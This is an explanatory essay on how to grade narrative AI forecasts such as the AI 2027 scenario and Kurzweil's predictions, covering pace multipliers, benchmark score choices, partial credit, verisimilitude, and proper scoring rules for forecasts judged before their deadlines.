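Neither author simply adopted these dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with a takeoff of about a year, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years. In August, the AI Futures Project calculated that a pace of 75% would bring an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% in early 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo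 moved his own forecast only one month earlier in response to the 75% result, because he was already relying on three other methods that gave similar dates.

### How the choice of score changes the result

Two forum posts graded the scenario's account of mid-2025 and came to opposite conclusions. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found only two quantitative predictions in that account, the scores on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and judged that agents were behind. It also criticized a public tracker that claimed 100% accuracy, because the claims the tracker had resolved were obvious, very general or already true. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025) used the same two benchmarks and found the predictions about a month late, but called the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close".

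Part of the difference comes from which scores are counted. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, whereas the October post used 80% for the same model and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29. The higher scores came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and having another system choose among them. One commenter objected that nobody outside the company knew how many attempts the model had made, and that the selection system might not work on other software. The author replied that the benchmark measures capability, regardless of cost.

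The starting score is also open to dispute. The same commenter noted that when *AI 2027* appeared, the highest score on the benchmark's official site was 65.4%, below the 72% its authors later used. The next table is based on an assumed straight-line rise to 85% at the end of August 2025, five months after publication.

| Starting score | Score reached | Months passed | Share of gain | Pace multiplier |
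|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74.5%, Opus 4.1 | 5 | 19% | 0.19 |
| 65.4% | 74.5%, Opus 4.1 | 5 | 46% | 0.46 |
| 72% | 80%, Opus 4.1 with parallel attempts | 5 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 72% | 82%, Sonnet 4.5 with parallel attempts | 6 | 77% | 0.64 |
| 72% | 81%, best by the end of 2025 in Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures | 9 | 69% | 0.38 |

The multiplier varies more than threefold for the same forecast. The first row follows the authors' choices and is the harshest. A grader who prefers parallel attempts should at least use them for the starting score too. Otherwise, part of the apparent progress comes only from changing how the test is run.

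The judgment "remarkably close" also depends on measuring the miss in percentage points. A score of 82% is three points short of the predicted 85%, but the whole predicted rise was 13 points, from 72%. Against the 74.5% result, *AI 2027* missed by 10.5 points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 2.5. Against 82%, the misses are 3 and 10 points. The October post's praise is therefore fair only if parallel attempts count.

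Describing progress as "a month late" can hide a slow pace in the same way. The post's author counted August as four months after publication and late September as five, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.8. At that rate, events that the scenario puts in January 2027 would happen around June. A commenter calculated that the parallel scores had risen by two points a month when the forecast needed three, a multiplier of 0.67.

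OSWorld raised a different problem because its makers had replaced the version that *AI 2027* used with a corrected one, OSWorld-Verified. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 38% to 65% by mid-2025. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on the corrected version in September, which is 89% of the predicted gain if we ignore the change of test. A commenter estimated that the best system would score only 55.6% on the original, or 65% of the gain. But the correction didn't make the test consistently easier. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36% between versions, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%, and the commenter withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slow. Epoch AI originally recorded the best score at the end of 2025 as 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6%.

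Graders of the coding time horizon disagree more about what the forecast was than about what happened. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures it, and Lifland and Kokotajlo used the version with 80% reliability. Progress scored 1.04 against a typical run of their April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. It scored 0.66 against the graph they shared at the time, which contained an error.

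Whether to use the published graph or the corrected trajectory depends on the purpose of the grade. Someone grading the published forecast should use the graph, because readers saw it and because a forecaster who can replace a faulty prediction after the results are in has an unfair advantage. The corrected trajectory is better for estimating future progress, since a drawing mistake doesn't affect how fast AI improves. If the headline average gave equal weight to five categories, switching between them would move it by about eight percentage points.

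The same ambiguity affects the checkpoint for the end of 2026. The April 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, gives a time horizon of about three working weeks by then. The newer model, set by hand to the same speed, gives about a year, roughly 17 times as long. A result of three months would be well ahead of the first trajectory and well behind the second, so a grader should choose between them before looking at the result.

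Sometimes the actual value can only be estimated. In the scenario, OpenBrain has trained a public model with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, but companies keep these figures secret and the estimate was very uncertain. For such a checkpoint, a range of multipliers reflects this uncertainty better than a single value.

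### Newman's objection

In spring 2026, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that the 65% average obscured the most important part of the forecast. The story depends on AI speeding up its own development. The authors measure this as uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software research, and they estimated that uplift had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. Newman thought the average mostly reflected measures that are only indirectly related to real-world capability, such as benchmark scores and data center construction.

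Kokotajlo replied that revenue is closely related to real-world capability and had by then exceeded the forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. Newman had cited an 80% score for revenue, but Lifland pointed out that this score averaged revenue with the lagging valuation.

Revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful, which a benchmark score can't establish, but it is weaker evidence that AI is close to doing AI research. The August update from the AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers and on its profit margins. Newman reasonably responded that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but lower than the benchmark scores would lead one to expect.

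Both authors said the 17% figure for uplift was easy to misread. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its randomized trial, in which experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The trial led them to lower their estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for April, although they thought uplift had grown over the year at roughly the expected rate.

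Newman accepted the clarification and corrected the post. The lower starting value still counts against the scenario, because an AI that gives less help than the authors thought is further from automating research. But a pace multiplier counts this error in the starting point as an error in the speed of progress.

### Why one multiplier can mislead

A simplified example shows how large the distortion can be. Uplift can be written as 1 plus an excess, so a company working 20% faster has an excess of 0.2. If the story's excess starts at 0.2, the true excess starts at 0.1, and both double every nine months, reality is always nine months behind the story. After nine months, the true excess has reached the story's starting value, so the multiplier is 0. After 18 months it is 9/18, or 0.5, and after 36 months it is 27/36, or 0.75. A grader would report that progress was speeding up toward the predicted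 pace, although the delay never changed.

The projected dates are even further apart. Dividing 21 months by 0.17, which assumes a constant ratio, moves the start of the takeoff from January 2027 to July 2035. Adding a fixed nine-month delay moves it to October 2027. Both calculations fit an uplift figure that looked very poor at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. A grader can guard against this by re-estimating the starting value separately and giving the projected date under both assumptions.

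The multiplier can also overrate a forecast. Suppose a story predicts that AI will double the speed of research after the first year. If reality matches the story for that year but the doubling never comes, a grader who measures the pace after 12 months will report a multiplier of 1. Progress will then run at half the predicted speed, which the grader could not have detected from the first year's data.

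This is a serious problem for *AI 2027*, because most of the progress in the story comes after AI has taken over much of the research. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected roughly the same technical progress as the scenario until the start of 2027, but doubted the next step, in which AI research no longer needs human input. Good results on the 2025 checkpoints can't settle that disagreement, since both sides predicted them.

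Dividing by 0.65 stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 18, but nobody in 2025 had measured the speed of a takeoff. The fivefold margin of error that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for 2027 would allow a takeoff of anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The difference between 65% and 75% is small compared with that range. It would be better to apply the measured pace only to the period before the takeoff and to forecast the length of the takeoff separately.

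Some events can't be used to measure pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines forecast, compared the scenario with the news in April 2026 and found many parallels. In the scenario's account of May 2027, the authorities sideline or fire some "AI safety sympathizers". In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on how its AI could be used, and a judge later blocked the order. If these counted as the same event, 25 months of the scenario would have happened in ten months, a multiplier of 2.5. It seems more reasonable to say that the scenario anticipated a conflict over safety but got its form wrong. FutureSearch's forecaster concedes that a story's accuracy is hard to measure, but still moved the company's median for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

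The scenario's events in China raise the opposite difficulty. In the story, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them a large share of its computing power. The AI Futures Project called this part "more of a miss" in August because it saw no sign of consolidation. The technical details held up better. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the scenario. No multiplier can combine a technical gap that is nearly as predicted with a political event that may never happen. Before calculating a speed, a grader has to decide whether events are still following the scenario, and here the answer differs between the technology and the politics.

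## Partial credit for claims that are partly right

A forecast can fail its resolution criteria and still get something right. Only some parts of a compound claim may come true, a predicted number may be close to the real one, or the event may happen late. The outcome may also be borderline, so that people who agree on the facts disagree about whether the claim came true. Graders often use a single label such as "partial" for all four cases, although each needs to be handled differently.

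### What verdict labels hide

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 69 forecasts that its authors have made since 2018 and graded a year later. It records 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% with half credit for partials, and 67% with full credit. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, with two hits and five partials, the rate could range from 20% to 70%, so the grade depends mostly on how much credit partials get.

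The State of AI Report defines a partial as a forecast that had the right direction but failed a specific condition. Its authors use the label more loosely. They gave a partial to a 2019 forecast that a Google breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning, because they found only about four. They gave another to the forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate the field, because they weren't sure how to evaluate it. They gave a third to the forecast that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections, although those elections hadn't taken place when the verdict came out, so the forecast was unresolved.

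Some of the hits are generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the record on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The record was 90.88%. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, missing both targets, yet the authors counted the forecast as a hit. They gave only a partial to a forecast of five start-ups when there were four. The authors publish a reason for every verdict, which lets readers find such inconsistencies, and they warn readers to be suspicious of partials because they grade their own forecasts.

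A scenario's score depends as much on which predictions are counted as on how they are labeled. In spring 2026, a public tracker of *AI 2027* sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions into six groups: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. If the "emerging" and not yet testable predictions are excluded because they have no firm verdict, the share rises to 87% of the remaining 31. Confirmed predictions alone make up only 26% of the 53.

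The 87% is too high. Events can confirm a prediction before its deadline but can rarely refute it that early, so a disproportionate number of the undecided predictions will probably fail. The 51% is somewhat too low because it counts nine predictions that nobody could test yet as failures. Excluding only those nine gives 27 of 44, or 61%, though ten of the 27 are merely on track. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* concedes that reasonable people can draw the line between "on track" and "open" in different places.

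### Compound claims and the Kurzweil gradings

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his first self-assessment, he counted 108 predictions and judged 102 (94%) entirely or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. Only 42% of their verdicts were true or weakly true (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*).

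Nine of the eighteen volunteers graded Kurzweil's statements. Armstrong gave each of them the statements in a random order, with a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false). They graded between 10 and 172 statements each, for a total of 531 verdicts. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the graders not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. Of the statements they graded, they marked 46% false or weakly false and about 12% "cannot decide".

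A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, was harsher. Of its 204 verdicts, 30% were on the true side and 57% on the false side. These volunteers chose which statements to grade, and their instructions didn't tell them to judge each statement separately, so one false statement could easily have lowered the grade of the next. We can't tell from Armstrong's figures how much of the difference this explains. The two groups' verdicts were still much closer to each other than either group's were to Kurzweil's.

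One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appears as two statements in Armstrong's list. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered whether the second should count. If a forecaster makes ten hard predictions and three come true, the success rate is 30%. Adding an easy prediction to each raises the rate to 65% (13 out of 20) if all the easy ones come true.

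Splitting can also be unfair to the forecaster. A commenter on Armstrong's results imagined four statements, with the last three depending on the first. If the first fails, a grader who splits them records four misses, while Kurzweil might count one. A grader can avoid both errors by dropping the parts that nearly everyone expected and grouping those that depend on each other, as with other related claims.

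Many compound forecasts also assert a cause. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. AI risks did reach the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the State of AI Report found no sign that an attack had prompted the debate. The attack, the debate and the causal link between them need separate verdicts, and the causal link is often the most valuable part of a narrative forecast.

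When a forecaster gives probabilities, scoring only the whole story can be badly misleading. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (Dunn 2018) describes a case with three claims, A, B and C, all of them true. A forecaster gives the full combination just 0.3%, but gives 80% to the story in which only A is false, and so gives B and C about 81% each. When the forecaster learns that A is true, nearly all of that 80% moves to the story in which only A is true. The probability of the full combination rises to 1.6%, so the logarithmic score improves from −5.8 to −4.1. Yet the forecaster now gives B and C only 3% each. If we instead add up the Brier scores for the three claims, the penalty rises from 0.72 to 1.88, which seems a much better description of what happened.

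### Late events and close numbers

Kurzweil called 12 of his 147 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. One was for a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second, which IBM was still building. That expectation is a weak basis for a grade because it is itself a forecast. A grader should mark such a claim wrong at its deadline and record the delay once the event has happened.

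But Kurzweil also has a better argument for partial credit. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it must convince judges that it is human, by 2029. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the bet if a computer first passed in 2033, but says that his own vision would still be more accurate, because critics like Kapor think he is wrong by centuries. Both points can be correct, because the bet depends only on whether a computer passes by 2029, not on how close each forecast is to the actual date.

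The ranked probability score is a way to give credit for being close to the date. It applies to outcomes that come in a natural order, such as years. Let F₁ be the probability that the forecaster gives to the event happening by the end of the first period, F₂ by the end of the second, and so on. Let O₁, O₂ and so on be 1 if the event has in fact happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. With r periods,

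RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fᵣ₋₁ − Oᵣ₋₁)²

and lower is better. The last period drops out because both F and O must be 1 by then.

Suppose the possible dates for AGI are 2027, 2028, and 2029 or later, and the last turns out to be right. Two forecasters both gave that outcome 10%, but one expected AGI in 2027 and the other in 2028. The Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared error on each one.

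| Probabilities for 2027, 2028, and 2029 or later | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34 | 0.7² + 0.9² = 1.30 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.9² = 1.34 | 0.2² + 0.9² = 0.85 |

The Brier scores are equal because that formula ignores the order of the years. The ranked probability score is better for the second forecaster, whose main guess was closer. (Some versions, including the one in *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018), also divide by r − 1, which would give 0.65 and 0.425 here.)

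This extra credit doesn't give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. The formula adds up ordinary Brier scores for a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the event will happen by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. A forecaster does best on each question by answering honestly, so the sum is also a proper scoring rule.

With yearly periods and no division, someone who is certain of a single year gets one penalty point for every year of error. If a computer first passes the Turing test in 2033, a forecaster who was certain of 2029 gets 4 points and one who was certain of 2129 gets 96. The smaller penalty for 2029 is the partial credit Kurzweil wants, though he would still lose the bet.

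The same method works for numbers, with ranges of revenue or test scores in place of years. The grader has to choose the ranges before seeing the result. A final category of "2029 or later" counts 2029 and 2060 as the same outcome, which would hide most of the disagreement between people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it in decades. When a narrative forecast gives a single number without probabilities, as many do, the grader can report only the size of the error, ideally next to the error of a simple forecast such as "no change".

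Some statisticians think a score should ignore distance. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked probability score and contrasts it with "local" scores, which use only the probability given to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score is local, and gives both forecasters in the table ln(0.1), or −2.3. A local score makes sense if a near miss is no more useful than a wide one, as may be true for someone betting on a match. For dates in AI forecasts, distance usually matters, because a company or government that prepared for 2028 could still use most of its preparations in 2029.

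### The philosophical dispute over closeness

Philosophers call closeness to the truth "truthlikeness" or "verisimilitude", and a false claim can have more of it than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the number of planets, which is now eight. The claim that the number is either less than or greater than nine is true, but the false claim that there are nine is arguably closer to the whole truth. Similarly, if AGI arrives in 2028, the forecast "not in 2027" will have been true, but "in 2027" will have given readers a better idea of when to expect it.

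Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argues that a measure of closeness to the truth can't also be a proper scoring rule. He starts from a principle he calls Proximity, under which a forecaster who has spread probability over several possibilities can't become less accurate by moving all of it to the one closest to the truth. He proves that a broad class of proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, violates this principle.

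To see why, suppose AGI arrives in 2028. One forecaster gave 50% to 2027 and 50% to 2029, and another gave 100% to 2029. Both put all their probability one year off, so by Proximity the second is at least as accurate as the first. But the ranked probability score penalizes the first by 0.5 and the second by 1. The central step in Oddie's proof is that the rules he considers must penalize an error made with 50% confidence less than half as much as one made with full confidence. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalties are 0.25 and 1. Two half-confident errors therefore get a smaller total penalty than one confident error, even when they are no closer to the truth.

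Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong a requirement. Someone can care about closeness and still think it better to spread probability over several wrong answers than to be sure of one. She proposes a weaker requirement, that moving probability closer to the truth should improve the score if everything else stays the same, and shows that some proper rules meet it. One applies the Brier score only to claims of the form "there are at most m planets". With years in place of planets, this is the ranked probability score.

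Schoenfield acknowledges that the ranked probability score can worsen when a forecast moves closer to the truth. In an example adapted from hers, AGI arrives in 2029, and a forecaster gave 91% to 2027, 1% to 2028, 3% to 2030 and 5% to 2031, which scores 1.68. Swapping the figures for 2028 and 2031 puts the 5% one year off instead of two, but the score worsens to 1.75. This happens because the swap raises the probability of AGI arriving before 2029, which was already far too high, from 92% to 96%. An improper rule based on absolute differences would avoid this result, but it would also bring back the incentive for forecasters to announce 0% when they believe 40%.

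Schoenfield's examples cover only certain kinds of possibilities, such as quantities on a line. McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, extends the result to any finite set of possibilities with a measure of distance between them. For each pair of possibilities, his method calculates the logarithmic score as if the two were a single outcome. It then adds up these scores, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. A forecaster who confused two similar outcomes loses little, because the score that treats them as one outcome has a large weight. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), the two forecasts in the table get penalties of 1.83 and 1.66, so the second is again better. This method could be useful for the endings of a scenario, which don't fall on a line, although someone would have to decide how far apart the endings are.

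The dispute is over whether a forecast that hedges between two wrong answers can be more accurate than one that is confident in one of them. Schoenfield and Dunn think it can. Their position is more practical for grading forecasters, because anyone who adopts Proximity must give up the guarantee that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

### Borderline cases and degrees of truth

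Even after a deadline has passed and the facts are clear, graders can disagree about a vaguely worded claim. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the Kurzweil exercise for predictions about 2019, using the 105 statements and five-point scale described in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*. The 34 graders gave 3,078 verdicts, about half of them plainly "false". They all agreed on five statements, including one that phone calls would routinely involve three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. The standard deviation of the verdicts on a statement averaged 0.97, where 2 would mean an even split between "true" and "false". It was highest, at 1.7, for the claim that computation is everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer is rarely an issue. The graders probably knew much the same facts about students and computers, but interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently.

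One response is to let a claim be partly true. The philosopher Robert Williams has extended accuracy scoring to theories in which truth comes in degrees. The outcome o, which was 0 or 1, becomes a truth value t anywhere from 0 to 1, and the penalty is (p − t)². If "the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil" is true to degree 0.6, a forecaster who gave it 90% gets a penalty of 0.09.

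A grader who dislikes degrees of truth can get the same ranking by polling people. If 60% of judges call the claim true, the forecaster's average Brier score across the judges is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

with t = 0.6, which comes to 0.33. The extra term, 0.24, is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect who did better. It measures how badly the claim was worded.

Grading claims by degree of truth changes what a forecast means. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that a claim will be clearly true and a 50% chance that it will be half true should announce 75%, the degree of truth they expect, rather than 50%, the chance that the claim will be clearly true. Forecasters need to know in advance that the grader will score them this way. The method also shouldn't be used for near misses. If there are four start-ups, the claim "at least five start-ups" is false, not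 80% true.

### Tetlock's fuzzy-set adjustment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied a similar idea to experts who insisted that they had nearly been right. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2017; first published in 2005) reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years. Experts rated three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth, from 0 to 10. Many of those who were wrong later defended their predictions, for instance by saying that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. The fuzzy-set adjustment treats a failed prediction as partly true when the expert offers such a defense.

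Giving partial credit for near misses has some merit. If a coup fails only because one officer changes sides, an expert who gave it 90% may have understood the country better than one who gave it 20%. Without an adjustment, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.04. If a grader decides that the coup came close enough to success for a truth value of 0.3 instead of 0, the scores become 0.36 and 0.01.

The objection is that this rewards excuses. In the example, the overconfident expert gains 0.45 and the cautious one only 0.03. People also rarely volunteer that a success was lucky, so the adjustments nearly all go one way. Worse, forecasters who expect leniency have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster can count on the grader to move the truth value of every failed prediction halfway from zero toward the stated probability. For someone whose real belief is q, the expected penalty from announcing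 p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)(p/2)²

which is smallest at p = 4q/(1 + 3q). A person who believes 40% should then announce 73%. The Brier score is no longer proper, because the forecaster's own claim has become part of the outcome.

Scoring would be fairer if outsiders set the truth values without seeing the forecasts, and adjusted lucky successes as well as unlucky failures. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a related procedure for vaguely worded published forecasts, in which impartial judges decide what happened. Such judges can say whether a job market was in turmoil, but will find it much harder to say how close a coup came to succeeding, because that depends on events that never took place.

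### Credit that can be fixed in advance

A grader can write most of the rules for partial credit before the results are in. For *AI 2027*, they might look like this:

| Way of being partly right | Claim in the scenario | Rule to publish beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Some parts hold | The stock market rises 30% in 2026, with Nvidia among the leaders | Two verdicts with half weight each; no credit for Nvidia if the market falls |
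| The number is close | The same 30% rise | The error in percentage points, next to the error of a forecast of no change |
| The event is late | Superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 | Wrong if they haven't arrived by March 31, with the delay in months added later |
| The case is borderline | The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | The average and spread of verdicts from seven people who haven't read the scenario |

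For the borderline claim, the grader can set only the scoring procedure in advance, because nobody knows yet how the judges will split. A grace period like Armstrong's two years is also acceptable if the grader announces it beforehand and applies it to rival forecasts too. Two years would be far too long for a scenario in which superintelligence follows full coding automation within about a year.

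Graders can't set the credit for near misses in advance, because they can't list every way an event might almost happen. A grader who finds a near miss informative can describe it beside the verdict without changing the score.

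## Scoring a predicted date before it arrives

Most claims in a narrative forecast are predictions that something will happen by a certain date. Such a claim can come true before that date but can't fail until the date has passed. A grader who scores the forecast before the deadline and counts only settled claims will therefore find many successes and almost no failures.

### Why early tallies lean toward fast progress

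Suppose a scenario makes 100 claims about the next two years. Each has a 50% chance of coming true in that time, and its daily chance of coming true stays constant until it does. After one year, about 29 will have come true and none will have failed, so the success rate among settled claims is 100%. Of the other 71, about 21 will come true during the second year, and 50 will fail on the last day of that year.

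In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in tests that ask AI models to forecast events that have already happened. They imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and offers to grade the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. One test set, whose questions were all settled by January 2024, included some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early, and at least 10% of another set was trivial for the same reason.

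Their remedy is to use a question only if the grader could have verified every possible answer by the time of the review. Someone grading *AI 2027* in December 2026 would have to leave out every claim dated 2027, including any that had already come true. The rule is safe, but it excludes the claims readers care about most.

The lean depends on how the forecaster words the claim. Paleka and colleagues also give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. By 2025 the question could only have been settled as "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, a prediction that open models will stay within six months of closed ones until 2030 can be settled early only if it fails. Narrative AI forecasts mostly predict that things will arrive, so their early tallies lean toward fast progress.

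Predicted numbers have the same asymmetry when the quantity can only rise, as with the best score so far on a benchmark. In October 2026, Todd looked back at predictions from March 2025 about the end of 2026 and found them too low. If results had been far below them, nobody could yet have called the predictions too high, because more than two months of the year remained.

A badly designed early score also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a rule that several forecasting sites used, which averages a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stays open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast from those two weeks makes up the whole average. If it doesn't, that forecast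 makes up only 2/52 of it. Someone who announces p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards expects a penalty of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is smallest at p = 0.74. The rule therefore rewards a forecaster who believes 10% for announcing 74%. Always dividing by the planned 52 weeks, and counting no error after the event, removes the distortion. Forecasters can notice such incentives. One of them, commenting on a question about an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook, wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, whereas a "no" was years away and would no longer matter by then.

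### Scoring the time that has passed

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, has a better method. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They don't know when those patients will die, only that it will be after the study ends. Statisticians call such data right-censored.

To apply the method, the grader needs the forecast as a distribution over dates. Let T be the date of the event. The density f(t) is the probability per year that the forecaster gives to dates around t, and S(t) is the probability that the event is still to come at t. The score at a review on date t is

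ln S(t) if nothing has happened yet

ln f(T) if the event has happened, at T

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, explain this rule as merging all dates after the review into one outcome, "not yet", because the grader can't yet tell whether the event will happen in 2029 or 2040. The rule then applies the ordinary logarithmic score to S(t), the probability the forecaster gave that outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that the rule is proper.

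The interim score is an instalment of the final one. By the chain rule of probability,

f(T) = S(t) × [f(T) / S(t)]

and taking logarithms gives

ln f(T) = ln S(t) + ln [f(T) / S(t)]

The fraction is the original forecast's density at T, given that the event had not happened by t. The final score is therefore the interim score plus a score for the rest of the forecast. A grader can review the forecast every year without counting any evidence twice.

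Here are two invented forecasts for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 2% |
| 2027 | 35% | 8% |
| 2028 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% | 15% |
| Later or never | 20% | 60% |

With whole years, the probability of the year replaces the density. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028. The scores then develop like this:

| Review | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster | Who is ahead |
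|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, no AGI | ln 0.90 = −0.11 | ln 0.98 = −0.02 | Slow, by 0.09 |
| End of 2027, no AGI | ln 0.55 = −0.60 | ln 0.90 = −0.11 | Slow, by 0.49 |
| End of 2028, AGI arrived that year | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | ln 0.15 = −1.90 | Fast, by 0.51 |

At the end of 2027, the fast forecaster has missed its modal year and is behind. AGI then arrives in 2028. Given no AGI by the end of 2027, the fast forecast gave 2028 a chance of 0.25/0.55, or 45%, which adds ln(0.25/0.55) = −0.79 to its earlier −0.60. The slow forecast gave 2028 only 0.15/0.90, or 17%, and loses another 1.79. The slow forecaster's earlier lead still counts in the final result, but the 2028 scores outweigh it. If AGI had arrived in 2029 instead, the slow forecaster would have won by 0.41.

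The ranked probability score also accumulates year by year. By the end of 2027, the fast forecaster's penalty is 0.10² + 0.45², or 0.21, and the slow forecaster's is 0.01.

### What the method needs

Above all, the method needs a full distribution, which few writers of narrative forecasts publish. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the timelines curves published with the AI 2027 scenario to two curves from forecasting platforms, which peak around the end of 2027 and have medians in 2031. As MIRI points out, the platforms were forecasting AGI and the scenario's curves were for superhuman coders. A grader would therefore have to score them against different events. The forecasting site Metaculus collects full densities for numerical questions. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it doesn't accept densities below 0.01 on its own scale,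 so nobody can receive a score of minus infinity for ruling out a date.

Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores are proper if the review date is independent of the event's date, given what the forecaster knew. A review planned for every December meets this condition. If graders publish reviews only after exciting news, readers will see the scores from eventful periods and miss those from quiet ones. Graders can reduce this bias by committing to a final review at the deadline, whatever happens.

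Graders should also not fill in the unknown outcome with the forecaster's own probabilities. Some older methods do something similar when they use the forecast under review to weight unfinished cases. In simulations with a known true distribution, Jonkers and colleagues found that such methods sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

A pause in AI development would cause a different problem. Suppose a government halts the training of new models in 2027, a year before AGI would have arrived. If the grader treated the halt as the end of the study and scored ln S(t), the end of the study would depend on the event being forecast, because governments are more likely to order a halt when AGI seems close. It would be better to ask forecasters for the probability of a halt as well, and to treat the halt as a competing outcome. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks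 Models* (Guan, 2021) provides a logarithmic score for competing outcomes, which remains proper if the study ends for unrelated reasons.

Even with a perfect distribution, an interim score doesn't test the probabilities given to dates after the review. If two people gave the same probabilities for AGI up to the end of 2027, they will get the same score at that point, even if one expects AGI in 2030 and the other expects it never to arrive.

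### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's review of August 13, 2026 is an example of grading with only single probabilities. On January 14, she had listed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by December 31, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She gave percentiles for quantities such as revenue, but for the tasks she didn't indicate when during the year AI might become able to do them.

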